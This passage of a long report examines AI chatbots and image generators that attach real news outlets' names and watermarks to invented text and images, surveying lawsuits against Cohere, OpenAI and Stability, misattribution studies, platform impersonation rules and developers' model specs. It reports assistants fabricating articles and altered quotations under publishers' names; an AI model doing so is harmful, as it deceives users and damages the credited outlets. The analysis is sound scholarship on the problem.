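Cohere also said it did not put the publishers' marks on anything "in order to pass them off" as the publishers' work. McMahon replied that the publishers were alleging exactly that, and called it "a classic passing-off claim". That description fits what the reader sees, Cohere's product under the Guardian's name. It fits less well with how the name got there, since no one at Cohere chose to put it on that text, though a trademark owner doesn't have to prove intent.

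Cohere pointed out that the complaint did not describe any actual customer who had been misled. McMahon held that it didn't have to, because the names were identical to the publishers' trademarks. She also thought confusion was especially likely because publishers have announced that they license their work to other AI companies. The complaint lists several of these deals, including those The Atlantic, Vox Media and Condé Nast made with OpenAI in 2024. Readers who have heard of them could reasonably expect a chatbot to have the real article.

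Cohere's objection may be stronger later in the case. The publishers' investigators were looking for failures, and it is unclear how many ordinary customers ask for an article by its title with retrieval switched off. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, whose staff may know that a model without web access can't look anything up. McMahon set aside two precedents about the number of confused consumers because courts had decided them after both sides had gathered evidence. The parties in this case have since had time to gather theirs.

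Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use, on the grounds that Command repeated a newspaper's name only to identify what the user had asked for. The publishers answered that, on this reasoning, anyone could sell a handbag as Chanel and say that the name merely identified it. McMahon agreed with them. A heading in her order reads "The Nominative Fair Use Doctrine Does Not Apply", but in the text below it she wrote only that she doubted the doctrine applied and would not decide the point yet.

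A model that writes "Here is the Kestrel News article" above invented text is labelling its own work as Kestrel's. A user who asks for an article wants the real one, so the label is inaccurate even though the user typed the name first.

Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a chatbot's answers. It relied on Dastar, a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court limited claims against companies that present someone else's content as their own. McMahon noted that the publishers alleged the reverse, that Cohere had presented its own content as theirs, and that nothing in Dastar prevented such a claim.

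The law firm Thompson Coburn considers the trademark ruling the most novel part of the order (*Cited and Indicted*, 2025). The court has not yet decided whether Cohere is liable. In June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms (Weld, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*, 2026). Both sides have until 18 December 2026 to ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (*Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere*, 2026). Its map of American lawsuits, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), still included the case among 139 suits at the end of August.

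### An encyclopaedia's name beside invented text

Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster have made similar claims. They sued the AI search company Perplexity in 2025 and OpenAI six months later, as Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains. In the OpenAI case, they allege that ChatGPT displays their trademarks alongside invented text and text with undisclosed omissions.

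The complaint about omissions goes further than the one against Cohere. Suppose Kestrel News reports that a bank has halted withdrawals at one branch because of a flood. A chatbot that repeats the report but leaves out the branch and the flood has invented no words, yet customers will believe Kestrel reported a crisis. But every summary leaves something out, so a court that accepted this argument would have to decide which omissions matter. Telling readers they are seeing an extract would reduce the problem, but it wouldn't help a customer who needed to know about the flood.

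Britannica and Merriam-Webster also claim dilution. The law protects famous trademarks from dilution even when no one is confused. If this claim succeeded, warning users about possible errors might not protect the AI company, because the harm would come from linking a respected name with unreliable text. A local newspaper might not be famous enough to make the same claim.

### Watermarks that nobody requested

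A British court has gone further than the American ones by deciding a false attribution case after a trial. Getty Images licenses photographs, and on its website it puts a grey banner with its name over each one until a customer pays. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, learned from huge numbers of pictures from the internet. Some of the images it generated carried versions of the watermarks of Getty or its subsidiary iStock. In one version of the model, the words "news photo" in a prompt could produce a Getty watermark.

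Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the image fits the prompt. It doesn't store logos separately and add them to finished pictures. If many of the news photographs in its training data had a grey banner across them, it learned the banner as part of how news photographs look. The model reproduced an identity signal as if it were part of the style.

Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, found that some of these watermarks infringed Getty's trademarks. She concluded that users with technical knowledge were unlikely to believe that Getty had supplied the pictures, but that a significant proportion of them would think Stability had trained its model on Getty's photographs under a licence. A significant proportion of less technical users of Stability's DreamStudio website would think that Getty had supplied the image or had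 some other business connection with Stability. As in the Cohere case, the existence of legitimate licences makes a false attribution easier to believe.

Stability argued that the watermarks were garbled. That might have warned users that something was wrong, but Smith found the examples before her clear enough to mislead. She also rejected the idea that users would consider themselves responsible for a watermark on their picture. People who ask for a photograph of a temple garden don't expect an agency's name on it.

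Getty's victory was still narrow. The finding on confusion rested on three images, and Smith said the analysis might differ for others. She found no evidence that anyone outside the litigation had generated a watermark with two later versions of the model. She wrote that the number of infringing watermarks British users had produced was "unknowable". Getty's claims of damage to its reputation failed for lack of evidence, and the court declined to rule on passing off, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

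Smith later refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. In her High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she wrote that Stability's main grounds had no real prospect of success. Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, as The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* notes. Smith allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright question, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear it.

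### How often assistants get the source wrong

Lawsuits rely on selected examples, so they can't show how common false attribution is. The largest test of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

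The average hides a large difference between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three had them in fewer than 25%. If the four assistants answered equal numbers of questions, the average for the other three was

(4 × 31% − 72%) ÷ 3 ≈ 17%.

One company's product showed this fault at least three times as often as its competitors' products did, so the company can probably reduce it. The assistants have also changed a great deal since the journalists tested them in mid-2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's versions behave.

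The 31% figure for sourcing problems includes answers that gave no source and therefore credited nobody. It is not the rate at which assistants invent articles. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers.

An earlier BBC study, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), came closer to measuring false attribution. The BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions about the news and checked the quotations they attributed to its articles. Of these quotations, 13% were altered or missing from the article cited. The assistants could search the web, unlike Command in the Guardian example. Access to the real article therefore reduces a model's need to invent things but doesn't guarantee that it will copy quotations correctly.

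Software can misattribute news even when no one has asked a chatbot a question. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software was condensing groups of notifications into short summaries. One summary of BBC News alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. It complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

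The false headline appeared under the BBC's name and icon, where its real headlines appear. Apple's software had rewritten the BBC's message before it reached the reader. A forger would have needed access to the BBC's systems to put a false alert there. The alert's location made it seem authentic to readers, because people assume that an alert from an app contains what the app's owner sent.

### Do readers blame the outlet?

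In a survey commissioned by the BBC, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), just over a third of British adults said they trusted AI to produce accurate news summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. When people saw errors in a summary, they blamed the news provider as well as the AI company, even if the AI had made the mistake.

This seems to conflict with the marketing research cited by Lemley and McKenna, in which people seldom blamed a clothing company for its supplier's behaviour. But those people knew the supplier was a separate business. Someone who reads a false headline under the BBC's name has no reason to suspect that anyone else wrote it, so the mistake looks like the BBC's.

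Survey answers are weaker evidence than behaviour. People who say they would trust an outlet less may keep reading it. Similarly, in the German experiments on fake sources, large gaps in stated trust led to fairly small gaps in belief. The difference also matters in court, because under the British rules that Smith applied to Getty's reputation claims, a trademark owner has to show that consumers have changed their economic behaviour or are seriously likely to. A newspaper would have a stronger case if it could show that readers who saw invented articles under its name were more likely to cancel their subscriptions. An experiment could test this by showing some people a false summary credited to a newspaper and others the same summary with no source, then offering both groups a subscription.

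The outlet may suffer even if readers don't blame it. A journalist can lose hours answering complaints about an article that doesn't exist, and anyone the invented article defames will probably contact the outlet first.

### Why a model invents an article

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. If asked for a Guardian article with a given headline, it will likely produce the headline, a byline, a date and several paragraphs in the Guardian's style. Its training data contains many such articles, so it has learned the pattern well. The exact wording of one article is much harder to reproduce, because that article may appear in the data only once, or not at all if it was published after the data was collected.

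The Nova example fits this explanation. The words "Nova", "massacre" and "survivors" could also describe the shooting in Nova Scotia, which Command evidently had some information about. It followed the familiar form of an anniversary article and filled in the event it had learned about. Nothing in this process checks the result against what the Guardian has published.

The way developers test models can make the problem worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. A model typically gets one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so a model trained to do well will always guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some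 threshold *t*, and taking away *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then earns

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by guessing.

A model has practically no chance of correctly guessing the full text of an article it has never seen, so even a small penalty for wrong guesses should make it admit that it doesn't have the article. But a model that has learned to guess on thousands of short factual questions may guess on these requests too.

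A model can credit a source with words it never published without anyone intending to deceive. The publishers call Cohere's conduct "knowing and willful" because the company has admitted that its models sometimes invent things and, they say, could stop it. That describes negligence more than forgery. A company can know that its model will make up some articles this month without knowing which newspapers it will credit, much as a carmaker can know that some of its brakes will fail without knowing which ones. That knowledge is a good reason to expect the company to fix the fault, but it doesn't help a model decide how to handle a particular request.

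### What the model should do instead

If Command had refused to discuss the Nova massacre, the user would have learned nothing about it, and the refusal would have implied that something was wrong with asking. Command needed to tell the user that it could not provide the article. It could then have said what it knew about the event in its own name, or suggested the Guardian's website.

The right answer depends on what the model has in front of it.

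| What the model has | What it can honestly provide |
|---|---|
| The text of the article | A summary or short quotations, credited to the outlet with a link |
| Only a headline or search extract | The headline, and a statement that it has not seen the rest |
| General knowledge of the event | An account in its own name, and a statement that the article is unavailable |
| A request for a made-up article, for example for a novel | The article, marked as invented |

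A developer can build much of this into the software without relying on the model's judgment. The program that runs the chatbot can check whether it has fetched a document and, if it hasn't, stop the model from presenting text as a named outlet's article. If it has, it can search the document for each quotation in the model's answer and remove any that don't appear there. This search would have caught the quotations that the BBC found were altered or missing from the source articles, but not a paraphrase that changes the meaning, such as Apple's false headline. A strict version of these rules would also stop a model from reciting a famous newspaper editorial that it has memorized accurately.

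Image generators need a different fix because they cannot cite a document. A developer can remove watermarked pictures from the training data, or scan each new image for known marks before the user sees it. A user who wants a news photograph loses nothing when a false Getty watermark is removed.

Providing the real article brings its own legal problems. The publishers also accuse Cohere of infringing copyright when retrieval is switched on, because Command then reproduces their articles too closely. In one of their examples, it copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with only slight changes. A model can still report the facts. McMahon wrote that there was "no question" that Cohere could republish the facts in the publishers' articles, although she let them pursue a claim that some of Command's summaries followed the originals too closely. A short account in the model's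 own words, with a link to the article, is the safest answer under both kinds of law.

A model without web access can't know whether Kestrel News has reported on the bank today. If it told the customer that no such article existed, and Kestrel had in fact published one that morning, the customer might leave their money in a failing bank. The model would also have misrepresented Kestrel News again, by denying a real report. It should instead say that it can't check, and that the customer should look at the websites of Kestrel News and the bank.

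## What do platforms and AI developers forbid now?

Most impersonation never reaches a court. Platforms decide whether to remove a forged report, and AI developers decide whether their models should help make one. Both publish rules, but only platforms can look at the account, its past posts and people's reactions before acting.

### Five platforms' rules

The five platforms below all ban impersonation, but they differ on whether the impostor must intend to deceive. X's *Authenticity* (2025) forbids impersonating people, groups or organisations "to deceive others". Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation*, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids using a name, image or likeness to deceive. It also forbids speaking for a person or entity without permission, and that rule doesn't mention deception.

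YouTube's *Impersonation policy* is closer to the trademark test, since it covers unauthorised impersonation that may mislead viewers in a harmful way. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) forbid impersonation "in ways that could mislead users". Under the rule in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), an account may not pretend to be someone else unless its display name clearly states that it is a fan or parody account.

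| Platform | Whom the rule protects | Intent or likely confusion | How parody and fan accounts must identify themselves | Who may complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | People, groups and organisations | Intent to deceive | A parody, commentary or fan label, a different profile picture, and a word such as "parody" at the start of the name and in the bio | The person or brand, and other users through a reporting tool |
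| Meta | People and entities | Intent for names and images, neither for speaking without permission | No marking rule in the policy | Any user |
| YouTube | People, entities and channels | Likely to mislead viewers | Fan channels must say so in the name or handle, and parody counts when YouTube reviews a complaint | Anyone who sees it |
| TikTok | Anyone an account pretends to be | Neither, as a missing label is enough | "Fan" or "parody" in the display name | Any user, with a separate form for trademark owners |
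| Bluesky | People and official groups | Could mislead users | A clear label in both the display name and the bio | The rule sets no limit |

TikTok's wording dates from September 2025. A new version of its guidelines took effect on 24 September 2026, but an automated comparison, ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, lists substantive changes only to the rules on regulated goods.

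X's rule used to be broader. It barred impersonation meant "to mislead, confuse, or deceive others", and now only "deceive" remains. But confusion still affects the penalty. If an account's affiliation is potentially confusing, X may make the owner edit the profile, and may suspend the account if it breaks the policy again. X can therefore correct an honest mistake without first determining the owner's intent.

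X's requirements for parody accounts took effect in April 2025. According to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s X Takes Aim at Parody Accounts in New Crackdown*, X said they would help users understand that such accounts were unaffiliated. Putting "parody" at the start of the name works much like the heading "Not Alan Clark's Diary", because readers see the disclosure before the borrowed name. Anthony Novak's imitation of the Parma police page would have met none of the requirements. Of the five platforms, only Meta and YouTube leave much room for parody without a disclaimer, which The Onion argues should be allowed. But Meta's ban on speaking for others without permission could cover a spoof if moderators read the ban literally.

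Labelled accounts can still mislead people, because someone scrolling through videos may see a party leader's face and never look at the display name. Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections, found TikTok accounts that called themselves fan accounts but closely copied politicians' own accounts. It described the fan account category as a loophole in TikTok's stricter rules for political accounts, and recommended verified badges for all political accounts in the EU.

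YouTube's policy is the most detailed on identity signals. It forbids typos, special fonts and extra punctuation that trick viewers, names that add "Official" or "Backup" to a creator's name, and copies of another channel's banner or colour scheme. The copy need not be exact, "as long as the intent is clear to copy the other channel". A moderator can see an intention to copy by comparing the two channels, which makes it easier to prove than an intention to deceive. A channel called "Kestrel News Live" with the broadcaster's colours would break this rule even if it had published nothing false.

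TikTok's guidelines also ban accounts that pretend to be a fake person or organisation to mislead people. The ban would cover an account for an invented newspaper such as the Denver Guardian.

### Who has to notice

An older policy from Twitter, now X, the *Misleading and deceptive identities policy*, explained that moderators might need a report from the person or organisation portrayed, since an outsider can't tell whether an account has permission. A rule that relies on such reports works only if someone files one. A broadcaster with a legal department can do so daily, but a retired correspondent may not know that the account exists.

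Small organisations have particular trouble stopping others from using their logos. SWGfL, a British charity, runs a helpline that passes schools' complaints on to platforms. SWGfL's *The Professionals Online Safety Helpline and TikTok* explains that the helpline can no longer report TikTok accounts just for using a school's logo. A school that has registered its logo as a trademark can use TikTok's trademark form, but few schools would have had a reason to register one.

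Lookalikes can also overwhelm a platform. Neowin's *Bluesky updates impersonation policy to fight fake accounts* cites an outside analysis in which about 44% of Bluesky's 100 most-followed accounts had at least one lookalike. Bluesky responded with stricter labelling rules and quadrupled its moderation team. The analysis did not measure how many people were deceived, and some of the lookalikes may have been harmless fan accounts.

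TikTok reports that over 96% of the content its automated systems removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it. The figure excludes any fakes the systems missed, such as the news accounts that Indicator reported.

### When the account is genuine and the video is fake

Impersonation rules mostly cover accounts. A man who posts the forged Kestrel bulletin under his own name and photograph isn't using his profile to impersonate Kestrel News, even though the video is made to look like Kestrel's. Platforms handle such videos under separate rules on manipulated media.

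X forbids deceptively altered or fabricated media that may cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. Versions 4 and 5 of the bank report could break this rule because they could start a bank run. But X says it may not act if it can't reliably tell whether something is misleading, and it would have very little time to find out during a bank run.

TikTok's rule fits the example better. It bans AI-generated or heavily edited content that misleads people about a matter of public importance, and its first example is content "made to look like it comes from a real news source". The wording covers appearance as well as names, so it could apply to a version 2 video with the broadcaster's graphics and no logo. TikTok requires labels on realistic AI content but considers some content harmful even when labelled. It allows humour and art, including spoofs.

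YouTube similarly warns creators that disclosing AI use is "not a free pass" to impersonate anyone. A labelled bulletin under Kestrel's name might therefore satisfy Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and still break YouTube's rules. YouTube's listed violations also include using an AI version of someone's voice, with false metadata, to pass off a fake speech as real, which is close to version 5.

### How X weakened its own authenticator

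A verification badge is useful only if the platform refuses it to impostors. Twitter used to give its blue checkmark to well-known accounts after checking who ran them. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, it began selling the same mark to subscribers for about $8 a month. Within days, an account with a checkmark, using the name of the drug company Eli Lilly, announced that insulin was free. Eli Lilly's share price fell more than 4% the next day, though the hoax may not have been the only cause.

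Before the change, a mimic, as signalling theory calls an impersonator, had to break into a verified account or fool Twitter's staff. Afterwards, it only had to buy a subscription. The price would have been negligible to the forger in the earlier example, who stood to make £10,000 from a false bank report. The badge also looked the same as before, so users kept treating it as evidence of identity when it now showed only that the account had paid.

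The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Of this, €45 million was for X's "verified" checkmark, and the rest was for shortcomings in its public archive of advertisements and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission found that the checkmark broke Article 25, which forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users. It reasoned that anyone could pay for the checkmark without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which made it hard for users to judge whether accounts were authentic and exposed them to impersonation scams.

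The Commission objected to X's claim that it had verified people when it had not. The act doesn't require platforms to verify anybody, so X could have sold a badge called "subscriber" or had no badge at all. X could reply that it had publicised the change and that many users knew about it, but the word "verified" and the familiar blue tick were more prominent, much as the heading was in Alan Clark's case.

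The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark. In February 2026 X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, alleging a superficial investigation and serious procedural errors.

An AI model's refusal to draw fake checkmarks would not have prevented the Eli Lilly hoax, because the impostor's checkmark was real. The hoax also bears on the argument that authenticating genuine sources is better than restricting copies, because authentication shifts the burden from the model to the credential issuer, which may earn money by issuing more credentials.

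### The US rule on posing as a business or a government

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, has had a specific rule on impersonation since 1 April 2024. The rule forbids two things in commerce:

1. falsely posing as a government body or a business, or as one of its officers;
2. misrepresenting an affiliation with one, including its endorsement or sponsorship.

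Either must be material, meaning likely to affect people's choices or conduct regarding goods or services. Fraud of this kind was already illegal, but the rule makes it easier for the FTC to recover victims' money in federal court and to seek civil penalties, which now exceed $50,000 per violation.

"Business" includes non-profit organisations and "officer" includes employees, so the rule protects Kestrel News and its correspondent when someone poses as them in their professional roles. A fake BBC report that advertises an investment scheme is a straightforward violation. The bank report is a harder case because its forger sells nothing. But a customer who withdraws money because of the report has changed their conduct regarding a service, so the forgery is arguably material. On that reading, the FTC's rule would cover some forgeries that trademark law might miss. It would still do little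 against a foreign government's propaganda unit, which the FTC could not easily bring to court.

The rule has no exact equivalent of an average consumer or a 15% threshold. It also largely does not restrict parody, because a spoof that nobody relies on isn't material.

In February 2024 the FTC proposed two additions. One would protect individuals, which matters for scams in which a caller clones a grandchild's voice, because the grandchild is neither a business nor an official. The other would make it unlawful to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. The FTC's announcement gave the example of AI platforms that create images, video or text.

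The agency's original 2022 proposal included a supplier provision without the knowledge requirement. The agency dropped it after critics warned that it could catch companies that had unknowingly sold ordinary services to a fraudster. The newer wording would help those companies, but it leaves unclear how much an AI developer must know to be liable. Google knows in general that some people will use its image generator to fake broadcasts, much as a telephone company knows that some calls are fraudulent. If that general knowledge were enough, nearly every general-purpose tool would be unlawful. But the provision would rarely apply if the developer had to know about a particular customer's plan, because fraudsters don't tell suppliers their plans. The FTC held a hearing on the proposals in January 2025 but had adopted neither by the end of that year.

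### Rules for users and instructions for models

AI developers publish two kinds of rules. Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model, and developers enforce them by monitoring use and closing accounts. Behaviour documents are written largely for the model, and developers train the model to follow them.

What a usage policy forbids users to do can differ from what a model refuses to do. Suppose a user asks for a plain news report about a hypothetical bank failure, then adds the Kestrel logo in an image editor and posts the result. The user has broken the usage policy, even though the model behaved properly. Conversely, a bank's fraud trainer might ask for a realistic forgery to show staff. The usage policy may allow this because the trainer isn't deceiving anyone, but a cautious model could still refuse.

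Usage policies can rely on intent because a company may be able to establish it later from a customer's activity, but a model usually can't judge intent from a request.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's main document on how its models should behave. It is separate from the usage policies, which set out how people should use the models, and from testing and monitoring. The usage policies forbid impersonation, along with fraud, scams and spam. They also forbid using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. This likeness rule resembles the likelihood-of-confusion test, but it applies only to people and so does not cover logos.

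### How the Model Spec works

OpenAI published a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red-line principles and basic hierarchy of instructions. The October 2025 text is therefore still a good guide to the mechanism.

Under the 2025 Spec, every instruction has a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Root rules are fixed, and only OpenAI can vary system rules. Instructions from developers, who build products on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines are the weakest, because context alone can override them. For example, a user's request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly suspends the guideline against swearing. The model should follow a user's instructions unless they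 conflict with something higher or fall into a category that calls for refusal or a safer answer.

Four parts of the 2025 text bear on imitation. None was written mainly for a case like the bank report.

In one of its red lines, OpenAI commits not to allow "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or the erosion of participation in civic processes. A campaign that orders hundreds of fake bulletins for hundreds of accounts fits that description. A single fake bulletin about one bank fits less well, because it is neither tailored to a particular audience nor produced in bulk.

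The Spec's rules on deception mostly cover what the model tells its user. The model should not lie to the user by default, but this is a user-level rule, so the user can waive it. Someone who asks the model to play a newsreader, for example, has agreed to hear things that aren't true. This makes sense within the conversation, where the only listener knows the model is playing a role. But it doesn't protect people who later see the newsreader's words in a group chat without that context.

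A section on creators' rights requires the model to respect intellectual property while remaining helpful. It is most useful against requests to reproduce protected works, such as song lyrics. A forged bulletin needn't copy any of Kestrel's reporting, though it may infringe Kestrel's trademark. A separate OpenAI rule against copying the style of individual living artists doesn't cover a broadcaster's house style.

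The clearest instruction applies to audio. A model that speaks may change its pace, accent or emotion on request, but must keep its preset voice and not imitate anyone else's. The Spec explains that custom voices might impersonate people or infringe voice actors' rights. Users can't waive this rule, and the model doesn't have to guess why someone wants a voice imitated. The rule covers the part of version 5 that forgers have found most useful. It also prevents some legitimate uses. For example, a user who is losing their voice and wants a copy of it would need a different product with its own consent checks.

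OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier edition as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". The 2025 edition has no section on organisations' names and logos, so a model that refused version 3 would need a more general reason, such as the rule against facilitating fraud. The refusal would be easy to justify if the user had mentioned betting against the bank's shares, and harder if the user had given no reason.

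### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI's new Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A request for a realistic bulletin with no stated purpose is one such situation.

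Two of the values, minimising harm and care, favour caution here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The bank's customers and the Kestrel correspondent are affected although they aren't in the conversation, and journalistic norms don't allow putting someone else's byline on invented news.

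However, the approach is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which is a reason to help. A screenwriter who asks for a bulletin on a real channel probably wants exactly that. The values don't specify how realistic a prop can be before its possible misuse outweighs the screenwriter's wishes.

Worked examples could settle it, but Mowshowitz criticises many of the new ones for having "overdetermined answers", so that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. For example, if a user asked for a forged broadcast and said it was for fraud, the model would refuse for several reasons at once, and a reader wouldn't learn how the logo affected the decision. Comparing versions 2 and 3 for a user who gives no purpose would be more informative.

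Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's description of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. For requests to imitate identity signals, this would tie the model's answer more closely to trademark, publicity and fraud law, which differ between countries and often depend on facts the model doesn't have.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from posing as a real entity, or inventing fake personas, in order to credit content to the wrong source or deceive people about where it came from, unless they have permission or a legal right to do so. This wording fits the bank report well because it covers organisations as well as people, and "fake personas" could include an invented correspondent. The consent exception allows a press officer to draft a statement for their employer.

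Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The constitution sets a high standard for Claude's own honesty, but the standard covers only sincere assertions, which are statements Claude itself puts forward as true. Persuasive essays and characters' lines written at a user's request do not count as lies. The constitution treats helping a user deceive others as a question of harm, which Claude should weigh against the benefits of helping.

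One suggested method is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. For version 4, the group would include screenwriters, teachers, fraud trainers and a few forgers. The best response might be a bulletin from an invented channel, which many of the screenwriters could use. But the method requires estimates of how many senders are forgers and how much the model would help them. Nobody has good figures for either, so Claude would have to guess, and a different guess could reasonably change its answer.

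Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans fraud, scams and other deceptive actions, and specifically bans impersonating an individual, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. A fake Kestrel byline would clearly break the impersonation clause if the user meant to deceive. The clause doesn't mention organisations, so the Kestrel logo alone would have to come under the general ban on deception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which would help the fraud trainer and the screenwriter.

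The safeguards on image and video generators have the same gap between people and organisations. Developers may have prioritised people because a fake of a person can humiliate them as well as mislead an audience. But the broadcaster's name probably matters more than the correspondent's to a customer deciding whether to join the queue at the bank.

### The bank report under each developer's rules

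In the table's example, a user asks for the false report without giving a purpose and plans to publish it as genuine. Each entry shows how a company's rules, as worded, would apply to this example, but the company might interpret them differently.

| Version | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic news style | The user breaks the ban on deceit, and the model has only the likely harm of the claim to go on | The user breaks the policy's rules on deception, and the model weighs harm against benefit | The user breaks the general ban on deception |
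| 2. One broadcaster's manner | As version 1, with no rule on an outlet's style | As version 1, unless the manner misleads people about the origin | As version 1 |
| 3. The broadcaster's name | The user breaks the ban on impersonation, and the model has no specific instruction | The user breaks the ban on false attribution, and the model uses its judgment | The general ban applies, because the clause on impersonation covers individuals |
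| 4. Name, logo, layout and byline | As version 3, with more foreseeable harm because of the realism | As version 3, with more weight on possible harm | The clause on individuals now applies to the byline |
| 5. Cloned face and voice | The user breaks the likeness rule, and a speaking model must keep its preset voice | As version 4, with the correspondent's interests added | The clause on individuals applies to the face and voice |

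All three companies forbid what the forger does in every version, because the forger means to deceive. Their rules differ much more in what they require of the model. Only the rule on preset voices directly covers what the model should do, and it applies to one part of one version.

The policies in the table give even less guidance when the user is honest. A teacher who shows pupils version 4 in a lesson and tells them it is a forgery breaks none of the usage policies. The 2025 Spec allows safer answers as well as refusals, so a model could offer the teacher a version with an invented channel. The Spec doesn't specify when a user's reason is good enough for the model to imitate the real channel.

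The behaviour documents are clearer about cases where the model misattributes something on its own initiative. If a customer asks for a Kestrel article that doesn't exist and the model invents one, it has told the customer a falsehood they never agreed to. This violates both OpenAI's and Anthropic's honesty rules, regardless of trademark law.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The 2025 edition of the Model Spec contained almost the same sentence.

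*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tested adherence more generally by checking 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' published statements about model behaviour. They generated prompts to test each statement and had the developer's own model judge the answers, reasoning that a developer's models should at least satisfy a judge from the same developer. Compliance differed by up to 20 percentage points between developers. The judge could share its developer's blind spots and be too lenient, so the true rate of violations may be higher.

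*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, looked for where such documents give too little guidance. The researchers wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as a user's wishes and the interests of others, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' answers diverged markedly in over 70,000 cases. The requests that produced the most disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all the OpenAI models tested to break their own Spec. Strong disagreement was therefore a sign that the text was unclear or contradictory.

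Neither study was designed to test the imitation of news outlets, and developers have since replaced the models. But a request for version 3 or 4 with no stated purpose has the features that produced disagreement in the second study, because it sets a user's freedom against harm to strangers and no specific instruction settles the conflict. Different models, or the same model on different days, would probably answer it differently.

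NewsGuard's audit of Google's image generator comes closest to a direct test, but the fake broadcasts the model produced don't show that it violated an instruction. Google addresses its policy to users, and the auditors weren't deceiving anyone, since they published the images as examples of fakes.

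## Which rule should a model follow?

None of the three companies' documents settles what a model should do when someone asks for the bank report under Kestrel's name without giving a reason. A developer that wants a firmer answer could choose from four rules.

- Rule A, the name ban: refuse any imitation of a named source.
- Rule B, the intent rule: refuse only when the request shows an intent to deceive.
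- Rule C, the signal rule: imitate style freely, but withhold any signal that would make the output pass for the source's own work once someone copies it out of the chat.
- Rule D, the label rule: comply with everything, and rely on labels and provenance credentials to tell people where the output came from.

### The case for and against each rule

The name ban is the easiest rule to apply, because a model only has to detect that a request names a source. A cover story doesn't help the user, since the ban makes no exceptions for purpose, and a broadcaster could check compliance by sending a few hundred test requests. But the ban also blocks a lot of honest work. The model would refuse a student practising the style of a famous magazine, or a press officer drafting a statement for her own employer. A forger could avoid the ban by asking for a report in the style of a serious public broadcaster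 and adding the name himself.

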